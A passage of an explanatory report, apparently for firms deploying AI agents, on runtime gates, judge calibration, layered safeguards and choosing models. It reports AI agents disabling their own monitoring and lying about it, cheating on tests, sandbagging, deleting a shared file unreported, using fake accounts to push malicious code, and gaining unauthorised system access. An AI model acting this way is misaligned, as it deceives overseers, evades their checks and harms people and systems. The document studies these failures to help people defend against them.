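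The monitoring system also needs protection. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October in which agents at OpenAI treated routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

No hostile user or planted instruction prompted either agent, so a firm should expect that an agent with access to its own monitoring might change it during ordinary work. The email assistant's credentials shouldn't allow it to edit its own log or switch off alerts. A separate alarm should sound if records stop arriving, because a broken monitor and a week with nothing to flag both leave the review list empty.

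## What outside checks can guarantee, and what several layers add

Some checks around the email assistant can guarantee that it never breaks a particular rule, while others only make a violation less likely. Ray's theory of runtime checks shows which rules allow a guarantee. For the other rules, firms often add a second or third imperfect check, and researchers have recently measured how much the extra checks help.

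### Rules that a gate can enforce exactly

Ray considers a gate that has to allow or block each action before it takes effect, when nobody can undo the action later. The gate enforces a rule exactly if it stops every violation and never interferes with a series of actions that complies. It can do so only if the rule meets two conditions:

- Every violation becomes definite at some particular step, whatever happens afterwards.
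- The gate can work out from the earlier actions, the proposed action and the facts available to it whether the proposed action would be that step.

These conditions are also sufficient, because a gate that keeps the record can refuse exactly the action that would break the rule. The assistant's three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Step at which a violation becomes definite | What the gate has to know | Exact enforcement? |
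|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap on payments to one recipient | The payment that takes the total over the cap | Today's total, the amount and the date | Yes |
| Nothing sent after the user withdraws access | The first message after the withdrawal | Whether the user has withdrawn access | Yes |
| No personal data to unapproved recipients | The moment the email leaves | The approved list, and whether the text contains personal data | Only if something can answer the last question without error |

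The cap has to take the date from a trusted clock, because an assistant that supplied its own date could reset its daily allowance at any time.

The rule on personal data meets the first condition but not the second. Pattern matching would find a phone number but miss a remark about the receptionist's diagnosis, so the gate has to rely on a fallible judge, usually a language model.

The firm can regain an exact guarantee by choosing a stricter rule that software can check, such as no email to anyone outside the approved list. This prevents every violation of the original rule, but it also blocks every harmless email to a new customer. The labels on private data described earlier are a compromise between the two rules.

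Other rules fail the first condition. Suppose a confirmation email must eventually follow every payment. However many steps pass after a payment, the email could still come. The gate therefore has to allow the payment, and it can't make the assistant send the email. The firm could instead forbid a new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed, or use payment software that holds the money until the confirmation goes out.

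Software can also analyse some sets of rules before anyone uses them. If totals only rise and the rules compare them only with fixed limits, as with caps and withdrawals, a program can always determine whether the rules would ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can do this in every case for a rule language with two shared totals that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. A gate could still enforce such rules, but the firm might not discover that one of them never applies.

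*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a similar trade-off between guardrails that cover a lot of behaviour weakly and ones that enforce a few limits strictly. In the paper's own system, a second model checks a conversational agent's replies in settings such as autism therapy at home. The paper doesn't claim absolute guarantees for this system, partly because social norms are hard to turn into criteria that software can check.

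### The best trade between misses and false blocks

For rules that need a judge, Ray uses a statistical result from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to find the best possible trade between misses and false blocks. For anything *x* that the check might observe, the likelihood ratio is

ratio = P(*x*, given a violation) / P(*x*, given a harmless action)

The best check blocks the observations with the highest ratios first and stops when the miss rate is low enough. Suppose a check can only sort emails to outsiders into four kinds:

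| What the check finds | Share of violations | Share of harmless emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name with medical or bank details | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| A name with an attachment | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
| A name alone | 12% | 30% | 0.4 |
| No name | 3% | 60% | 0.05 |

Blocking only the first kind gives a miss rate of 40% and a false-block rate of 2%. Blocking the first two lowers the miss rate to 15% but raises the false-block rate to 10%, and blocking the first three gives a miss rate of 3% and a false-block rate of 40%. Any other rule with a 15% miss rate would let through some emails with high ratios and block others with lower ones, so it would stop more harmless emails.

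Adding a second judge with the same information can't beat this limit, because any way of combining the judges gives some probability of blocking each kind of email, and the lemma covers every such rule. Real judges fall short of the limit, though, so combining them can still help. In a small comparison by Ray, averaging three judges' scores gave an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.814 for the best of the three alone. Ray did not test whether chance could explain the difference.

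To move the limit itself, the check needs better information and must be able to use it. Ray gave judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call was authorised because the instruction came from the user, and the other was unauthorised because it came from a tool's output. A judge that saw only the calls would have had to guess. When also told the source of each instruction, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters managed 56.1%, and one with 0.5 billion did no better than guessing.

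For chatbots, a check may need the model's response as well as the prompt to judge whether an exchange is harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 exchanges with seven open-weight models and found that at least 93% of the responses to malicious prompts were safe. Guards trained to recognise harmful exchanges scored up to 0.885 when given the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when given the prompt alone, on a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall.

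### What a calibrated threshold promises

A firm can set a judge's threshold from labelled violations, using the method described earlier for guard models. If future violations resemble the labelled ones, the expected miss rate is no higher than the firm's target, however good or bad the judge is. This guarantee doesn't limit false blocks, and it holds only on average over the sets of examples the firm might have collected, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that misses more violations than the target allows.

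Longer tasks need a stricter threshold. If a task has up to *H* actions and the firm accepts a probability *δ* that the gate misses a violation somewhere in it, then

tolerated miss rate per action = *δ* / *H*

For a task of ten actions and a 5% overall risk, the tolerated rate per action is 0.5%. The firm then needs at least 199 labelled violations, because with fewer the method blocks every action. It could instead set the threshold from at least 19 whole recorded tasks, but then entire future tasks have to resemble the recorded ones.

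Ray had only 35 violations from AgentDojo and used half of them at a time to set thresholds. With a 5% target, all 23 judges had to block everything. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

The guarantee can also fail if blocking changes what the agent does next. A refused agent may try another approach, and its new proposals may not resemble the labelled violations. Records from an agent without a gate can't show whether this will happen. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically until a gate blocks something, after which one stops safely and the other may propose a new violation.

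The firm therefore has to test the agent with the gate running. Ray ran a small agent through AgentDojo's 949 attacks under three conditions:

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |

The lenient gate's effect was not statistically significant. In a rerun of 389 of these attacks, 29 succeeded only without the lenient gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Ray takes the 22 as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next. Some of them may be due to chance, because successes without any gate also fell from 45 to 38 between the two runs.

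A gate can block fewer harmless proposals at the same risk if it takes its earlier decisions into account. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, with the risk held at 5%, a gate that used the full history blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and step.

Attackers can break the promise more directly by changing the text that the judge reads. Ray tested one fixed change of this kind, which left the requested action the same. It raised the miss rates of eight out of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each action by at most *η*, the guarantee weakens to

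risk per task ≤ *δ* + *Hη*

With a 5% target, ten actions and an *η* of 20 percentage points, the right-hand side is 205%, so the bound guarantees nothing. A stricter threshold can restore the guarantee only if the firm knows that *η* is below *δ*/*H*, and nobody yet has a way to verify this for attacks that reword a text. The cap and the withdrawal rule don't have this weakness, because rewording a text doesn't change the sum of the day's payments.

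### Filters with less computing power than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves another limit, which concerns computing power. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model, and some way of producing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

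The proof assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's weights during use and must let nearly all harmless prompts through. It also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that are quick to seal but take at least a set amount of computation to open. The model has enough computing power to open them, but the filter doesn't. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles since 1996, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.

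A second theorem covers filters on the model's output. It applies even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only when the harm is very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

The theorems show that such models can exist, not that any model on the market is one. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its model is contrived, but notes that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real thefts. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), by the same researchers, adds that a filter imposed by outsiders has to work for every model, since outsiders can't see inside. A deployer is in a slightly better position because it can choose its model and test that one, although tests might not reveal a hidden way of triggering harm.

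Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their second theorem doesn't cover harm that is easy to recognise. For example, software can check whether a payment exceeds a cap, however the request was worded. The theorem on prompts also doesn't apply to filters as powerful as the model or to probes that read its activations, and neither theorem affects limits that don't involve classification, such as withholding a password from the model. The researchers nevertheless conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". That conclusion is too broad for an agent whose worst actions software can check exactly, but it is a fair warning to a firm that expects a small text classifier to catch every misuse of a much larger model.

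### The arithmetic of layers

Since no single judge is reliable enough, firms stack several. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual argument for layers is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose one check misses 17% of harmful actions, as Claude Code's reviewer did in Anthropic's 52 real cases, and a second misses 10%. If their errors are independent, 0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7% of harmful actions get past both. If everything that gets past the second check also gets past the first, 10% get past both, and the first check adds nothing.

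Between these extremes, the result depends on the correlation *φ* between the two checks' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *φ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For 17% and 10%, a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint miss rate of 4.0%, more than twice the figure for independent errors.

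If any layer can stop an action, each added layer can increase the number of harmless actions blocked. If one check wrongly blocks 4% of harmless actions and another wrongly blocks 2%, together they block between 4% and 6%, or 5.9% if their errors are independent. When the checks' errors overlap more, they block fewer harmless actions in total, but there are more harmful actions that every check misses. A check that differs from the others therefore catches more harm but also stops more harmless work.

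### How far the errors of real checks overlap

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. The checks were a layer of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and four language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checks | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
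| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge did about as well together as multiplication predicts, whereas the two judges let through almost five times as much. Yang expresses this as the number *n* of independent checks that would do equally well. If each check misses a share *p* and the stack misses a share *P*, then

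*n* = ln *P* / ln *p*

For the two Claude judges, *n* is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of what an independent check would. When a referral to a person counts as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks across all the pairs, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65.

Using judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairing a DeepSeek judge with each of the others gave values between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as pairing two Claude judges. If the checks that miss 17% and 10% had a correlation of 0.43, the median between judges, they would jointly miss 6.5%. With a correlation of 0.014, the median between rules and judges, they would jointly miss 1.9%.

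A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the actions that all three missed but another check would catch. The rules caught about 21 on average, and a fourth judge caught between five and six. Adding a set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the stack caught nothing new because the judges already caught those actions.

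These results are a good reason to combine different kinds of check, but they don't prove that rules and judges fail independently. Yang detected no correlation between their errors, but the sample was too small to rule one out. All the actions came from the project that built the rule layer, and no attacker was trying to get past the checks. On one set of actions, mostly involving cloud systems, the rules missed 53%. Even if their errors were independent of the judges' errors, rules that weak would still let through about half of what the judges missed. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every check missed most cases, the rules' and judges' misses were only about halfway between full overlap and independence.

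A judge's miss rate also depends on whether referring an action to a person counts as catching it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals count as catches, but 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if somebody reads the referrals and stops the harmful actions, and people asked to approve agents' actions often fail to do so.

A firm can also run the same guard on both the request and the answer. Ball and colleagues tried this with 1,097 prompts designed to get past safeguards, using models modified to answer harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the requests and 59% to 67% of the answers to those requests, so 20% to 23% of the prompts got through both checks. With ShieldGemma, 66% to 71% got through both. Some of those answers may have been harmless, so these combined figures are upper limits on how often both checks missed a harmful exchange.

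Checks miss some of the same cases partly because those cases are hard for any check. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on the method. If a harmful command looks like routine maintenance, a second judge reading it may make the same mistake as the first. Comparing an account number with the firm's records is more likely to catch something the judges missed, because it uses a fact that isn't in the text.

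### When the layers run together

Attackers can adapt to a whole stack of safeguards, and one layer can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested both effects with seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. The safeguards included a guard model, probes and a system prompt that encourages refusals. The attacks were automated and adapted to each defence.

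The guard model alone cut attack success from 74% to 3%. The full stack cut it to 2%, but the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from chance. A second type of attack got past the same guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget, so even the strongest layer's miss rate depended on the attack.

The researchers also tested the other six layers together without the guard model. Attacks on this stack succeeded on 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for its best single layer. The expected rate, based on tests of each layer separately, was 47%, so the stack achieved less than half of the expected improvement. The researchers then tried four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than the stronger safeguard alone.

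False refusals were also worse than expected. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, 60 were refused by at least one of the seven layers when each was tested separately. Together, the layers refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. Two of the layers change the prompt or how the model answers, and combining them produced refusals that neither caused alone. Ordinary requests would probably be refused less often, and layers that only allow or block an action wouldn't interact in this way.

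A firm therefore has to test its checks together. It can measure their overlap by running every check on the same labelled actions, including those that another check has stopped. It usually can't measure this from live logs, because later checks never receive the actions that an earlier one blocks. If none of 175 harmful test actions gets past all the checks, the firm can be 95% confident that the checks together miss fewer than 1.7% of harmful actions of that kind.

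The firm should repeat the test when a judge's underlying model changes, but it may not notice the change. In Yang's study, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches sent to Claude Opus 5. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each call.

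## What still depends on how the model was trained

These safeguards only work if the deployer chooses to use them. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model to break into other people's computers won't install a guard model or keep a log, and another deployer's safeguards have no effect on that person's copy. The developer of a hosted model can still refuse requests or close the account, but once a model has been downloaded, any remaining protection has to be in its weights.

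Trained refusals offer little protection in open-weight models, because people can alter the weights and share the result. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of a counterterrorism centre at West Point, reports that in a pilot benchmark, altered open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI regards the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

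A developer can also limit what a model can do. Before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect, using tasks that each required the model to write a working attack on a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. With three attempts at each task, a version trained with the security-related material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

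Moonshot's effort to cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The new model's score was therefore still 48 percentage points higher than Kimi K3's, and would have been 57 points higher without the cut. Maier explains that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, and that the ability came with broad coding data. A developer that wants a strong coding model may not be able to remove much more of this ability.

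One developer's restraint also applies only to its own model. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker can download that model instead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the cybersecurity risk. A delay at least gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the model.

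The best way to address this gap is to defend the targets. A server with the latest fix resists the same attack from any model, including models whose developers removed nothing. Moonshot adds that open access helps defenders, such as teams that audit old code. However, Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws, which are dangerous because many organisations haven't installed the fixes yet. A bank with a security team can install them within days, but a small clinic may take months.

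### Harm in harmless-looking pieces

A deployer that installs safeguards can check only what passes through its own systems. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing as an example. A fraudulent email can have the same text as an honest marketing email, with the harm in a link or attachment that the sender adds later. Neither the model that writes the text nor a safeguard that checks the request can distinguish the two.

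A better judge wouldn't help, because the check needs more context. If a request makes up the same share of dishonest traffic as of honest traffic, Ray's likelihood ratio for it is 1, and blocking it stops equal shares of both.

The email firm can supply some of that context for its own assistant. A daily cap of $10,000 per recipient allows a $9,000 payment to each of five new recipients, but a second cap on the day's total would stop them. No such total exists across separate companies, because they don't share logs. The developer of a hosted model sees requests from many deployers, but not requests to its rivals or to downloaded models.

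Training does less to close this gap than one might expect, because the model often knows even less about the user than the deployer does. Training matters more when agents divide work among themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another pooled their work and reached results that none could have reached alone. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately can miss a shared plan, whereas training that makes agents unwilling to join one would apply to all of them.

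However, the pieces usually have to come together somewhere before they do damage. A phishing email reaches a mailbox and a stolen password reaches a login page, so the people who run those systems can check for both, though this protects only the systems that have such checks.

### Faults that nobody can afford to find

An agent can cause harm without taking a forbidden action. It might leave a serious fault in a technical report, a program or a contract, by mistake or on purpose. Every tool call it made could comply with the rules, so somebody has to judge the work itself.

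If a share *b* of the work is faulty and a reviewer recognises a fault with probability *s*, then

average number of reviews per fault found = 1 / (*b* × *s*)

Suppose one report in 100 has a serious fault, and an expert who spends two hours on each report recognises one in five of these faults. The expert has to read 500 reports on average, which takes 1,000 hours, to find one fault. If the work is beyond the expert's ability, the chance of recognising a fault may be close to zero, and extra hours won't help.

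Automated tests are cheaper, but agents can pass them without doing the work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. In 37.1% of the passes, the model cheated, for instance by looking up a published solution. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Those audits covered different runs, so the difference doesn't measure how much cheating they missed, but a firm relying on their figures would have expected far less cheating.

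This kind of cheating leaves evidence in the record, such as a web search. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, may leave none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "diffuse sandbagging" as one way a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI also warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful.

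Checking work is often much easier than doing it. A computer can check a formal proof that no employee could have written, and an accountant can reconcile a ledger faster than compile one. A firm can also plant known faults in finished work to estimate *s*, then keep its agents to tasks where *s* is high enough. But these checks require a precise definition of a correct result, which nobody can give for a business strategy or a legal opinion. For such work, the firm depends on the model's training to keep *b* low.

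### When the developer changes the model

The firm's test results apply only to the model it tested. A hosted model can change without much notice, as Yang found when an older Claude model answered requests meant for a newer one. Developers also retire models. DeepSeek retired V4-Pro around the time it launched V4.1-Flash, according to a report Constantin cites.

The firm has to test again after each change, and ruling out rare failures takes many runs. By the formula given earlier for false alarms, a firm needs 373 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails in less than 0.8% of runs. If the true rate were only just below 0.8%, 373 runs would almost certainly include at least one failure, so the firm would need a larger test.

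Few small firms will do this for every update. The rest can stay on a fixed version if the developer offers one, keep a second model ready, and enforce the most important limits, such as the daily cap on payments, in ordinary software.

A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model avoids unannounced changes that could invalidate its tests. But if the model has a dangerous fault, the fault remains until the firm replaces its copy, whereas the developer of a hosted model can fix it for every customer at once.

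### How much the choice of model matters

Although deployers can't retrain a model, they can choose a different one. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of safety results. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

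Cheating here includes tampering with the score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An AI office assistant could easily do something similar.

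| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how a particular model will behave. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A firm that chooses open weights for their stability may therefore get a model that cheats more often.

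Some added layers reduce failures by less than the widest of these gaps. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang reports that five models told to cheat succeeded about 79% less often when one fixed policy applied to their tool calls. Kouremetis tested instructions alone. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. The next table compares these results with the effects of changing the model and of the proxy that Millstone and colleagues placed between agents and their tools.

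| Change | What the test counted | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | Cheating on ordinary tasks | 80% |
| One fixed policy on tool calls | Successful cheating by models told to cheat | About 79% |
| Strict instructions | Cheating on cybersecurity tasks | 74% |
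| Proxy with data and permission rules | Exposed data and forbidden changes | Over 99% |

The tests differ too much to rank the changes precisely, but we can roughly compare their sizes. If a layer cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating by 79%, the model would still cheat in 13% of runs, more than Gemini 4 Neon does without the layer. Getting below GPT-6.2 Astra's rate would take three such layers with independent effects, and real layers are seldom independent. The same layer would reduce Claude Fable 5.2's rate from 4.1% to about 0.9%, nearly the same as switching to GPT-6.2 Astra.

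A firm with a poor model therefore gains most from replacing it, as the prompt-injection tests on Claude Code and Codex also suggested. Once the firm has one of the better models, adding a good layer can matter as much as switching models again. The proxy is an important exception, because it reduced failures as much as the largest change of model in the table. This was possible because its rules concerned named fields and permitted changes, which software can check. Software can't check whether an agent freeing up space is deleting the wrong file unless somebody has recorded which files are in use.

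These rankings can also hide differences between scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the others. If that scenario resembled the firm's work, the average would greatly understate the firm's risk, so the firm should look at results for individual scenarios where it can.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains the difference, a low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weak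 evidence of how a model will behave in real work.

### Whether defences belong in the model or around it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from their phishing example that safety isn't a property of the model, because it depends on who uses the model, for what purpose and in what setting. They therefore argue that defences against misuse belong mainly downstream, a view they kept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). For phishing, they prefer email filters, browser protections and secure operating systems to restrictions on what a model may write. They also recommend safeguards against misbehaviour that deployers can build, such as least privilege, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

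Experiments with groups of agents support the view that an agent's surroundings affect its behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94% of cases after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

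A single cheating rate for each model can't capture such differences. These differences also suggest a safeguard for deployers: an approval gate that blocks a bad piece of work should keep it out of the record that other agents read.

However, agents can keep cheating after the surroundings that encouraged it have changed. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Training must explain part of that readiness to copy. It probably also explains much of the difference between models in Gray Swan's results, because the models faced the same scenarios.

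The argument for safeguards added by deployers is stronger for misuse, where the model lacks facts about the user, than for misbehaviour by the model itself. The agent that deleted another team's file wasn't serving a dishonest user, and better training might have made it check first or admit what it had done. Cheating on small tasks may also be a warning about larger ones. Cawley (2026) reports this interpretation of the tracker in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and InternetUA cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

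People who want to rely more on training also doubt that external safeguards can keep up with models' capabilities. AISI has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, and Ball and colleagues have proved that some filters must fail against some models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* rates safeguards as "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it when the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

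METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report's argument in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low. They attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to either safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

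The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. They gave Anthropic's safeguards only limited credit, even though Anthropic can read its models' full reasoning and activations, so a deployer with less access should be cautious about its own safeguards. But they also gave limited credit to the models' training, which Anthropic controls.

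Limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Automating research and causing harm covertly are different abilities, though both could grow as models improve.

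Defenders of the downstream view can answer that many failures still require a gap in the safeguards around the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a test environment was misconfigured. Correctly configured network restrictions would have stopped them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security, but also to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

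The critics reply that people will sometimes misconfigure a limit, and the outcome then depends on how the model behaves. Under the earlier bound on expected loss, *n* × *p* × *D*, the firm can tolerate a fairly high probability of failure *p* if the possible damage *D* is small, as with the email assistant's $20,000 account. If an agent writes the software that enforces the firm's limits, *D* has no such obvious ceiling, because one hidden fault could remove those limits. The firm then has to rely much more on a low *p*, which it can influence mainly through its choice of model.
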